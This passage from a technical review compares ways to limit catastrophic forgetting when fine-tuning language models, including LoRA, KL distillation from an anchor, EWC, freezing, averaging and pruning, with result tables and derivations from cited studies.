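| Programming questions, four epochs | 47.0 / 51.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 35.8 / 65.2 |
| Mathematics questions, four epochs | 64.2 / 59.0 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 58.0 / 61.6 |

In every row, a lower rank meant less learning and less forgetting. As Biderman and colleagues point out, it is trivial that a model which changes less also forgets less. The harder question is whether LoRA forgets less at the same target accuracy. Their results at other training lengths allow a rough answer:

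| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | 22.4 / 61.7 (20 billion tokens) | 21.8 / 59.9 (4 billion) |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3 / 62.0 (16 billion tokens) | 22.4 / 62.9 (4 billion) |
| Programming questions | 49.8 / 63.1 (4 epochs) | 49.7 / 44.6 (8 epochs) |
| Mathematics questions | 62.5 / 59.9 (4 epochs) | 64.1 / 59.9 (2 epochs) |

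On Python code, LoRA's advantage in retention shrinks from seven points to two. On both kinds of mathematics, full fine-tuning has the better trade-off and reaches it with a half or a quarter of the training. LoRA has a large advantage only on programming questions. Biderman and colleagues similarly conclude that LoRA seems preferable for programming and full fine-tuning for mathematics, and that differences between datasets make a general verdict difficult.

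Even the programming result may depend on the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate for target accuracy, then traced each curve by varying the length of training. In their search on programming questions, full fine-tuning reached at least 90% of its best score at two other learning rates. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have caused much less forgetting than the run in the table.

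They also trained on a broad mixture of conversations, mathematics, science and code. After two epochs, full fine-tuning retained slightly more than LoRA at any rank (66.0 against 64.9–65.3). It retained less than LoRA only after six epochs (62.1 against 62.9–65.7), and its chat quality had hardly improved since the second epoch.

On the programming questions, the researchers compared LoRA with two standard ways to prevent overfitting. Dropout randomly disables parts of the attention layers during training, and weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Models trained with either method learned and forgot about as much as models trained with plain full fine-tuning, and weight decay made results worse in long runs. This is a weak test of regularisation as a guard against forgetting, because weight decay does not pull the weights towards their original values. Full fine-tuning also reduced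 the variety of programs that the model wrote, and LoRA reduced it less.

### A scaling law for forgetting

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found a more pessimistic pattern. He trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, either on instructions or on news articles published after the model's pretraining. He measured forgetting on encyclopedia text, as the cross-entropy between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's. Forgetting was close to a straight line in the loss on the new data:

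forgetting = s − c · L_new

The slope c was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, and the line explained 95% and 97% of the variation. Lowering the new loss by 0.1 therefore raised forgetting by about 0.17 or 0.11, largely regardless of rank. The new loss itself followed a power law in the number of trained weights P and training steps N:

L_new = C · [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ + L_min

The exponents and other letters are fitted constants (this α is not LoRA's scaling factor). Training more weights or taking more steps reduces the bracketed term, which lowers the new loss and increases forgetting.

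If this law held generally, choosing a rank or stopping early would only move the model along a single trade-off curve between learning and forgetting. Kalajdzievski draws that conclusion, but the runs behind the main fit were short (260 steps), used one model and did not include full fine-tuning. When he checked the fitted line against other methods and very different numbers of trained weights, it tended to underestimate forgetting.

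Even at rank 8, where it forgot the least, the model refused fewer harmful instructions after fine-tuning. The original model refused 32 of 50. It refused 24 after training on the news and 16 after training on the instruction dataset, although neither dataset was meant to change this behaviour.

### How rank, learning rate and layers affect retention

Kalajdzievski's law covers training only up to the point where a model starts to overfit. After that, the model can keep forgetting while its performance on the new task gets worse. *Mask the Target* (Xu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, trained for three epochs on 3,000 worked mathematics solutions. The table shows changes in perplexity, so a negative number means improvement. Before training, perplexity was 3.21 on the new task and 16.46 on WikiText, a set of encyclopedia articles.

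| Rank | Learning rate | Change on new task | Change on WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0005 | −0.38 | +2.95 |
| 32 | 0.0005 | −0.31 | +3.98 |
| 64 | 0.0005 | −0.16 | +5.99 |
| 128 | 0.0005 | +0.05 | +10.54 |
| 64 | 0.0001 | −0.38 | +2.39 |
| 64 | 0.0003 | −0.31 | +4.22 |
| 64 | 0.001 | +0.04 | +10.69 |

Reducing either the rank or the learning rate improved both learning and retention. The paper's main figures for LoRA, a rise in perplexity of 37% on WikiText and 42% on a set of passages from novels, come from rank 64 at a learning rate of 0.0005. The model learned less than half as much at that setting as at a gentler one, so the figures overstate how much a well-tuned LoRA run forgets. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the rise on WikiText was still substantial, at about 15%. In a larger test, Xu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical papers with four kinds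 of adapter. Perplexity rose by 15–20% on WikiText and 25–33% on the novels.

Thinking Machines Lab swept learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. A comparison that uses the same rate for both methods therefore favours one of them. Full fine-tuning may damage the model needlessly at a rate suited to LoRA, while LoRA may learn and forget little at the lower rate.

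This matters for the most dramatic recent result in LoRA's favour. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, trained older models for 20 epochs on 1,000 puzzles about family relations, with a loss only on the one-word answer. They then measured perplexity on general text:

| Model | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 24.4 | 24.9 | over 1,000 |
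| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 14.2 | 14.5 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 23.5 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 14.6 | 137.3 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 10.7 | 20.7 | over 1,000 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 9.1 | 9.8 | over 1,000 |

Full fine-tuning destroyed the models' general command of language, while LoRA mostly preserved it. But both methods used a learning rate of 0.0002, which is reasonable for LoRA but high for full fine-tuning. LoRA also trained only attention layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rank. The results for the small Pythia models show that using rank 16 does not guarantee that LoRA will limit forgetting. Curth and colleagues suspect that Pythia did worse than GPT-2 because its adapters also covered the attention layers' output matrix, but they did not test this by changing the adapted layers within one model.

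*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) provides better evidence that LoRA itself helps. Its models forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning even when both methods fit the new task equally well, so underfitting can't be the whole explanation. But with large learning rates, LoRA forgot more. The paper links this to "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the updated weight matrices that don't resemble any of those in the original matrices.

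Applying LoRA only to attention layers, as early work did, makes the model learn less. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters on the MLP layers learned better than attention adapters with about the same number of trained weights, and that adding attention adapters to the MLP ones did not improve learning further. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of LoRA's improvement came from the MLP layers. Neither tested how the choice of layers affects forgetting. Leaving layers out may well protect old abilities, but a fair test would compare runs at equal accuracy on the new task.

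Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when the adapters were on all layers, had enough capacity and were trained with a suitable learning rate. In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. The lab did not measure forgetting, but its results suggest that LoRA can seem to forget less partly because a poorly tuned run learned less. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) saw that tuning can create such a difference in learning. Full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2–3 points at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, but the gap closed on the one type of model where they chose both learning rates by the same search.

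### Variants built for retention

A high-rank adapter may use only a small part of its rank. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measure this with the effective rank. It starts from the correction's singular values, which give the strength of the correction in each of its independent directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then

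effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.2. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters with a rank of 896 had an effective rank of only 361, and the proportion in use fell as the rank rose. Sawada and Goyal therefore add a reward to the training loss for spreading the correction more evenly. They trained on a million tokens of mathematics, translation and instructions in Hausa:

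| Method | Perplexity on the training mixture | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| LoRA with the reward (weight 0.1) | 4.53 | 14.7 |
| Full training of the same matrices | 5.64 | 16.6 |
| PiSSA | 4.29 | 21.6 |
| VeRA, SVF and TinyLoRA | 9.7–11.5 | 13.0–13.2 |

The reward improved both learning and retention. A smaller weight, 0.01, also improved retention on two models with three billion parameters at every rank of 16 or higher. The last row shows that a variant can appear to prevent forgetting because it barely learns the new data.

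At rank 896, an adapter on these matrices can represent any change that full training can, so the differences between the first three rows must come from how each method reaches its solution, not from a limit on rank. The experiment also complicates the account based on intruder dimensions, because nearly all of the correction lay in such directions both with the reward (97%) and without it (96%), yet the amount of forgetting differed greatly. These results are based on perplexity in small models, so it is too early to say whether the gains extend to reasoning or safe behaviour.

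Other variants change the adapter's starting values. PiSSA fills A and B with the strongest directions of the original matrix, and MiLoRA uses the weakest. *Least but not Last* (2026) tries the directions in between. In one of its tests, starting with directions about a third of the way down the ranking from strongest to weakest gave 93.7% accuracy with 2.2 points of forgetting. MiLoRA was close, at 93.4% with 2.1 points, while PiSSA gave 93.3% with 4.6 and standard LoRA 93.0% with 6.6. Full fine-tuning forgot less than standard LoRA in this test (5.3 points) but more on another dataset (2.7 points against 0.4), so which of the two forgets less can depend on the task.

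*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty on changes to the adapter's weights θ. In its simplest form the penalty is

λ · Σᵢ hᵢ(θᵢ − μᵢ)²

where μᵢ is a reference value for each weight and hᵢ estimates how strongly the model's loss on old tasks depends on it. The estimate comes from a Laplace approximation, which treats the old loss as a quadratic bowl around the reference values. Weights that matter little to old tasks can then move freely. The penalty reduced forgetting by roughly four percentage points compared with plain LoRA, and a larger λ preserved more but slowed learning. The method needs some data to stand in for the old tasks, and it protected the model better when those data covered more of them.

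### Adding an anchor to LoRA

An engineer can combine LoRA with distillation from the anchor, because LoRA limits the form of the weight change and distillation penalises its effect on the outputs. Switching off the adapter also gives the anchor's predictions without a second copy of the weights. PiSSA and similar variants move part of W into the adapter at the start, so the frozen remainder is no longer the original model, and the engineer has to keep the adapter's initial values to rebuild it.

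Xu and colleagues found that each training step took 18% longer on a seven-billion-parameter model, and peak memory rose from 26.4 to 29.0 GB. A second copy of the weights would take about 14 GB, so the increase is consistent with the adapted and frozen models sharing one copy, although the paper's hardware notes describe both models as held in memory.

They use a penalty that leaves out the label, which they call target-masked KL. It is almost the same as the loss in LP-SFT, but covers the whole vocabulary instead of ten alternatives. An ordinary KL penalty splits into two parts:

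KL(p‖q) = [p_y ln(p_y/q_y) + (1 − p_y) ln((1 − p_y)/(1 − q_y))] + (1 − p_y) · KL(p_rest‖q_rest)

Here p_y and q_y are the probabilities that the anchor and the fine-tuned model give to the label, and p_rest and q_rest are their distributions over all other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. The bracketed term penalizes any change in the label's probability. In the earlier example, raising D's probability from 0.05 to 0.525 while keeping the ratios among A, B and C fixed gives a KL of 0.54, all of it from the bracketed term. Xu and colleagues drop that term and the factor (1 − p_y) and keep only the final KL, which is zero in this example.

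The next table shows perplexities for standard LoRA adapters.

| Model and text | Before | LoRA | LoRA with target-masked KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters: mathematics (target) | 3.21 | 3.05 | 2.87 |
| 0.5 billion parameters: WikiText | 16.5 | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| 7 billion parameters: medical papers (target) | 7.18 | 6.43 | 6.55 |
| 7 billion parameters: WikiText | 8.7 | 10.3 | 8.5 |

On the larger model, the penalty removed the forgetting but reduced the learning by about a sixth. In a separate test on a chat model, instruction following stayed within a point of the original with the penalty and fell about five points with plain LoRA. On the smaller model, plain LoRA was overfitting at that learning rate, which is why the penalty appears to double the learning. At the gentler rate of 0.0001, plain LoRA improved the target perplexity by 0.38 and raised WikiText's by 2.39. With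 the penalty at the same rate, the target perplexity improved by 0.29 and WikiText's rose by 0.20. The penalty therefore reduced the learning somewhat here too, but it removed over 90% of the forgetting that remained after the learning rate was lowered.

It is less clear how much the masking contributes. In a direct comparison on the small model, an ordinary KL penalty prevented 85% of the rise on WikiText and the masked version prevented 88%. In the paper's main comparison, the ordinary penalty prevented only 73%. The researchers attribute the difference to having tuned the penalty's weight there, but tuning should have improved the result. L2-SP, the penalty on weight changes mentioned earlier, prevented 14% in the same comparison.

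Riemer and colleagues also trained with LoRA, so the heavy forgetting that their ordinary KL penalty prevented had occurred despite the low rank.

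## Constraining outputs compared with constraining weights

LoRA is one of several methods that limit forgetting by limiting changes to the weights. Another is a penalty on weight changes, which prevented far less forgetting than a KL penalty on outputs in the test by Xu and colleagues. However, there is a mathematical reason to expect the two kinds of penalty to behave more alike than they did in that test.

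### Methods that act on the weights

In the table, θ stands for the weights during fine-tuning and θ* for their starting values.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step |
| L2-SP | Adds λ Σᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Adds (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss, where Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on weight i |
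| Freezing | Keeps chosen layers, or single weights, at θ* |
| Weight averaging | After training, replaces θ with (1 − a)θ* + aθ |
| Small or adaptive learning rate | Takes shorter steps, either throughout or when the loss is high |

If a weight starts at 0.5, weight decay pulls it towards zero, while L2-SP pulls it back towards 0.5. EWC (2017) also pulls weights back towards their starting values, but it pulls harder on the important ones.

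Unlike distillation, EWC needs no extra forward pass during training, but it has to store θ* and the Fᵢ. At two bytes a value, these take 28 GB for a model with seven billion weights, twice as much as a frozen copy of the model. *SLE-FNO* (2026), a paper on networks that simulate physical systems, notes that large values of Fᵢ or λ can restrict the weights so much that later tasks become hard to learn.

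### EWC as an approximation to distillation

Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ. In a given context, the KL divergence between the original and new predictions is

KL = −Σᵧ p_θ(y) · [ln p_θ+Δ(y) − ln p_θ(y)]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens y. For a small Δ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

ln p_θ+Δ(y) − ln p_θ(y) ≈ gᵧᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHᵧΔ

Here gᵧ is the gradient of ln p_θ(y) with respect to the weights, and Hᵧ is the matrix of its second derivatives. We then average both terms over y.

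The gradient term averages to zero. Multiplying gᵧ by p_θ(y) gives the gradient of p_θ(y) itself, and the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. For the other term, differentiating twice gives

Hᵧ = (second derivatives of p_θ(y)) / p_θ(y) − gᵧgᵧᵀ

The first part again averages to zero, for the same reason. Only −gᵧgᵧᵀ remains, so

KL(original‖new) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, with F = Σᵧ p_θ(y) gᵧgᵧᵀ

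averaged over the contexts in some body of text. F is the Fisher information matrix. It has a row and a column for every weight, which for seven billion weights means about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal entries, Fᵢ, each of which is the average squared gradient for one weight. The approximation then becomes ½ Σᵢ FᵢΔᵢ², which is exactly the EWC penalty for λ = 1.

EWC is therefore a simplified form of distillation from the anchor on the same text. L2-SP simplifies it further by giving every weight the same Fᵢ.

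### Where the approximation fails

The Taylor expansion holds only for small changes. In the earlier example, the original model gives token D a probability of 0.05. If fine-tuning raises D's logit by 0.1, the exact KL and the quadratic formula both give about 0.00024. If it raises D's probability to 0.525, the exact KL is 0.54 but the formula gives only 0.22. The error is largest for tokens the original model considered unlikely. When a token's probability goes from 0.001 to 0.5, the exact KL is 0.69 and the formula gives 0.02. This kind of jump happens when the fine-tuned model gives a new, wrong answer to an old question.

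Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes a separate error. Suppose 100 weights all add to the same logit. If they all rise by the same small amount, the logit moves 100 times as far as it would for one weight, so the KL is 10,000 times as large. The diagonal formula adds 100 separate effects, so it understates the KL by a factor of 100. If half the weights rise and half fall by that amount, the logit doesn't move, but EWC still penalises the change.

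The Fᵢ can also go out of date, because EWC computes them once, at the starting weights. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, used Fisher values to choose which weights to freeze in two Qwen models, then recomputed the values after 40 epochs of fine-tuning and chose again. The weights chosen both times made up only 47% of all those chosen either time in one model, and 55% in the other. Distillation avoids this problem because it compares the two models' predictions at every step.

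Many papers also estimate a different quantity under the same name. The derivation averages over the model's own predictions, but *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), for example, defines F with the labels in the data. If the model already fits those labels, the gradients are close to zero. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that Fisher values computed after training had converged made the EWC penalty about a ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss, too small to have any effect, so the researchers computed them at epoch 10 instead. Drawing outputs from the model, as the derivation requires, reduces the problem when the model is still unsure of some outputs.

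But even a crude Fisher estimate predicts forgetting better than plain distance. *MIXSD* measures whether a weight change lies mainly along sensitive directions. It divides the change's Fisher-weighted size by that of a change of equal length in a random direction. Across about 40 checkpoints for each of three models, this ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, compared with 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for the squared length of the change. However, the researchers estimated the Fisher values on examples from the same five benchmarks used to measure forgetting, which an engineer protecting unknown abilities could not do. In *RL's Razor*, the Fisher-weighted change predicted forgetting much less well than the KL itself, so the approximation may lose much of the information.

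### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared distillation directly with most of these methods. They first asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if all 20 answers were right and as unknown if none were. The questions covered four kinds of fact, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book or film.

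They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known facts, which teach only the answer format, and 8,000 unknown ones. To see whether learning the unknown facts had damaged old knowledge, they tested the model on held-out known facts of the same four kinds.

With SFT, the model learned the format in the first epoch or two, and its accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, with each method at its best setting.

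| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 pull towards a snapshot | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Distillation from a snapshot | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Distillation kept 12.8 points more of the held-out facts than SFT but scored 1.2 points lower on the new facts. LoRA, the best of the methods that constrain weights, kept 5.4 points more than SFT. Stronger weight penalties did not close the gap. With λ raised to 100,000, EWC kept 86.9% of the held-out facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones. Training failed completely with the strongest weight decay.

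Distillation also worked on larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, held-out accuracy was 85–86% after SFT and about 95% after distillation. SFT did more damage to facts that the models had known less firmly, meaning that they answered correctly with some prompts but not others. SFT lowered accuracy on these facts from about 63% to 45% on Llama and from 68% to 49% on Qwen2.5-7B, while distillation kept it at 62–65%.

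The pattern was different for facts at the edge of the small model's knowledge, those it never gave as its top answer in the initial test. It got about 16% of them right before fine-tuning. SFT on the full mixture left this at 14% and distillation at 13%, but training on known facts alone reduced it to about 5%, so training that teaches only a format can still suppress some knowledge.

### The choice of snapshot, weight and temperature

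The anchor in these runs was a snapshot taken after one epoch on known facts. Anchoring to the original model worked worst of all the snapshots tested. The model learned new facts more slowly and ended with the lowest held-out accuracy, though some of the lost accuracy may reflect trouble with the answer format rather than forgetting. Snapshots from later epochs did progressively worse than the one-epoch snapshot, because those models had already begun to forget. Zhu and colleagues also anchored to the original model when teaching news, which may help explain their poor result.

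As expected, the model learned quickly but forgot more when the weight λ was 0.1 or 0.5. At 1.5, it forgot much less but needed many more epochs to learn the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues chose a weight of 1. Temperatures of 2 and 4 made learning smoother but protected old facts less well than temperatures of 0.5 and 1, which suggests that the anchor's most likely tokens matter more here than the many unlikely ones.

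Another test supports that interpretation. Matching only the anchor's 76 most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, reduced forgetting to about 3 points, about the same as matching the whole vocabulary. Matching 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as SFT. Khanbayov and Kurban showed that rescaling removes any limit on how much probability can move to tokens outside the matched set, but this did no visible harm in this experiment.

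### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues also investigated three possible reasons why new facts displace old ones. The model may run out of capacity. Training on new facts may teach it to answer without regard to what it has already learned. New facts may also disturb old ones that the network represents similarly.

To separate these, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases, but it lost 39 points on held-out places after training on a million realistic names and at most 4 after training on a million random identifiers. The amount of new material was the same, so neither a shortage of capacity nor a general habit of guessing would explain the difference.

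They then replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random ones. The table shows how similar the original model's internal representations of the names were to those of real cities (cosine similarity in the last layer), and the forgetting after 10,000 new facts.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
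| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference to forgetting, which changed by at most three points.

The paper explains these results by treating the network as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key kₓ (a vector that represents it), each answer y has an output vector uᵧ, and the score of an answer is uᵧᵀWkₓ, where the matrix W stores all the facts. One SFT step on a new subject with answer a changes W by

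η(u_a − ū)k_newᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The score of answer y for an old subject therefore changes by

η · uᵧᵀ(u_a − ū) · (k_new · k_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece relative to Italy by 2 for Bergadena. If the overlap with Milan is 0.7 (and both keys have length 1), the same step raises Greece relative to Italy by 1.4 for Milan. If Italy was ahead by only 1 for Milan, the model places Milan in Greece. With an identifier whose overlap with Milan was 0.1, the step would have raised Greece relative to Italy by only 0.2 for Milan.

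The shifts from many new facts partly cancel, and the net shift grows with √S, where S is the sum of the squared overlaps. An old fact is more likely to survive if its answer started with a larger lead over other answers, which is consistent with the greater loss of half-known facts.

The measured similarities don't fit this formula at face value, though. A million identifiers at 0.45 give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names at 0.71 give at most about 7,000, yet the names caused more forgetting. The similarity figures may include a large, harmless component that all text shares. The theory also assumes that keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts have the same answer, which was not true of the experiments. The paper presents the theory as a qualitative account.

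Distillation also reduced drift in the network's internal representations. During SFT on realistic names, the middle-layer representations of held-out places drifted by about 11%, measured as one minus cosine similarity. With random identifiers, or with distillation on realistic names, the drift levelled off at about 5%, most of which came from learning the format.

### How strong is the case for outputs?

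The case for constraining outputs starts from the claim that equal changes to the weights can have very different effects on old predictions. In the associative memory, storing a fact about Bergadena changes W by the same amount as storing one about a random identifier, but it affects Milan much more. A limit on the size of the change restricts both equally. The correlations in *MIXSD* support the claim, which is a good argument against weight decay and L2-SP but a weaker one against EWC, because EWC crudely accounts for the effect on outputs.

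A penalty on outputs must also protect predictions on text that it doesn't cover. This was fairly easy in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, because half of the training examples were known facts of the same four kinds as the test. They did not test whether the model kept other skills, such as mathematics. Padmanabhan and colleagues applied a KL penalty to news articles and tested abilities unlike news. The penalty protected these abilities well in one model and not at all in another.

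It is less certain that the comparison gave the weight-side methods a fair chance. EWC needs data that represent the old knowledge, but the model's pretraining text was not available, so the researchers estimated the Fisher values on a sample of the known facts in the training set. Distillation didn't use pretraining text either, so it had no unfair advantage in this respect, but a broader sample might have helped EWC. The model also already predicted the labels in the sample well, which made the gradients used for the estimate small and possibly unrepresentative.

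The researchers tested LoRA only at ranks 16 and 64, where it kept 81.4% and 83.4% respectively, so a higher rank might have done better still. They used the same learning rate for all the methods, having chosen it for SFT by weighing learning speed against forgetting. The table includes no runs with a smaller learning rate or with weight averaging.

Finally, the advantage should carry over to ordinary fine-tuning data, which rarely consist of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and comparing distillation with training only the attention layers. A larger model judged the answers against reference answers after epoch 4. The last column gives accuracy on held-out facts after epoch 5.

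| Method | Share of answers preferred (%) | Held-out facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |

Attention-only training, which constrains the weights, kept slightly more facts than distillation but produced somewhat worse answers. Neither difference is reliable. The 0.8-point difference in facts is about two of the 229 tested. The judge scored 200 answers, and its results for the same untrained model ranged from 37.8% to 39.8% across three evaluations. Attention-only training did best at epoch 2, when 50.3% of its answers were preferred and 85.2% of the facts were intact, nearly matching distillation. SFT alone scored 86.9% on the facts after epoch 3, higher than either method at the end, so stopping early might have been enough. The Alpaca test did not include an L2 penalty, EWC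 or LoRA.

### Freezing layers and single weights

In the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues froze different parts of the network and found that retention depended on how much the unfrozen parts could learn. The MLP layers process each token separately, and the attention layers combine information from different tokens. Freezing did well on Alpaca because the model didn't need to learn many new facts.

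| Weights trained | New facts (%) | Known facts in training (%) | Held-out known facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All MLP matrices | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| MLP input matrices | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| MLP output matrix | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| Attention | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |

Training only attention taught the format but almost none of the new facts, so it is useful only when the facts in the training data are incidental. On the two larger models, training all the attention matrices still caused forgetting, and the researchers had to train just one of those matrices to prevent it.

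A frozen layer can still produce different outputs, because trainable layers before it change its inputs. Aguilar demonstrated this with a small image network trained first to recognize 100 kinds of object and then to read house numbers. With 55% of its units frozen, the network kept 43.8% accuracy on the old task when the connections from trainable units into frozen ones were cut, and 5.7% when they were left open.

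Engineers can't easily cut these connections in a language model, where every layer reads from and adds to the same running representation of the text. Aguilar's method, guarded freezing, instead freezes the weights whose changes would disturb the outputs most. A weight that multiplies input xⱼ and feeds output u gets the score

rᵤ² · E[xⱼ²]

where E[xⱼ²] is the input's average squared size and rᵤ estimates how strongly that output affects what comes next. Twelve short prompts and a forward pass are enough to compute the scores.

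To test the method, Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts over 40 epochs, with a high learning rate chosen to cause forgetting. Retention is the model's lowest score across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. The original model scored 57.7%. The methods in the last four rows freeze all attention weights plus 35% of the MLP weights, and differ only in how they choose which MLP weights to freeze.

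| Frozen weights | Retention (%) | New facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 98.8 |
| Attention | 35.6 | 99.0 |
| Random choice | 42.6 | 99.4 |
| Score from a pruning method, Wanda | 45.8 | 98.7 |
| Guarded freezing | 50.2 | 99.0 |
| Fisher values | 51.1 | 98.9 |

Guarded freezing prevented about three-quarters of the loss without reducing learning, and selecting weights by Fisher values did as well, within the margin of error. So a method that constrains weights can work when it selects them by their effect on outputs. Fisher information was much more useful here than in the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, where it gave EWC only a small advantage, although the models, tests and training lengths all differed.

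Choosing which weights to constrain only at the start can be a mistake in long runs. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, after 160 epochs, guarded freezing kept 4.3 points more than the method using Fisher values computed at the start. Recomputing the Fisher values every 20 epochs removed the difference. In three other settings, the two methods' results were too close to tell apart.

Guarded freezing also kept 5 to 6 points more than LoRA on two small models at similar accuracy on the new facts. Both methods stored the original weights at the same numerical precision, which matters because rounding can freeze weights unintentionally. Aguilar estimates that, at this learning rate, rounding in ordinary 16-bit training discards typical updates to 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's MLP weights. The published comparisons don't include a KL penalty, so they can't show whether guarded freezing matches distillation.

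### Averaging and pruning after training

An engineer can also repair the weights once training is over. The KL approximation shows why averaging might help. If the averaged model keeps a share a of the change Δ, its divergence from the original is about

½ (aΔ)ᵀF(aΔ) = a² · ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Halving the change therefore cuts the KL to a quarter. If the new skill falls by half or less, the trade-off is favorable. Both this result and the approximation hold only for small changes.

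Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, tested averaging and then proposed a more selective method. They first tried undoing the smallest weight changes. Undoing up to 90% of them hardly affected the new task but left severe forgetting, and going further reduced both the forgetting and the new skill. Their own method ranks each change by

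|Δᵢ| − m · |Δᵢ|/|θᵢ*|

where m is the average size of the original weights in that matrix, and undoes the changes with the lowest scores. The formula equals |Δᵢ| · (1 − m/|θᵢ*|), so it is positive only where the original weight was larger than average. In effect, the method prefers to keep changes to large weights and to undo changes to small ones.

The next table shows results for Llama3-8B. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then the average over general knowledge, Chinese, mathematics and programming.

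| Method | Textual inference (RTE) | Question answering (WikiQA) | Cloze test (Winogrande) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.9 / 62.0 | 91.3 / 62.0 | 51.9 / 62.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.0 / 14.0 | 96.6 / 12.4 | 82.0 / 17.1 |
| L1 penalty on weights | 84.3 / 56.2 | 94.5 / 58.0 | 73.7 / 59.0 |
| Weight averaging | 88.9 / 43.3 | 95.8 / 12.6 | 83.0 / 50.5 |
| LoRA | 86.6 / 62.0 | 95.5 / 62.0 | 81.0 / 61.4 |
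| Pruning the changes | 89.7 / 62.4 | 96.4 / 62.9 | 82.4 / 61.8 |

LoRA and pruning prevented almost all the forgetting, and the models still learned most or all of what full fine-tuning taught. Constraining weights can therefore protect old abilities, at least on these tasks. But the tasks mostly teach a model to give short answers in a fixed form and require few new facts. Full fine-tuning also reduced the programming score to zero in all three columns, so most of the damage may have come from a change in answer format or from too high a learning rate.

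Averaging was much less dependable, recovering most of the loss on the cloze test but none on question answering. In the fictitious-authors experiment by Prashant and colleagues, an equal average of the old and new weights forgot more than plain SFT (15.7 points against 9.6 on Qwen3-4B). Choosing the settings by accuracy on the new task probably favoured harsh training runs here, since only those retain enough of the new skill after averaging halves the weight change.

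### Learning rates that follow the loss

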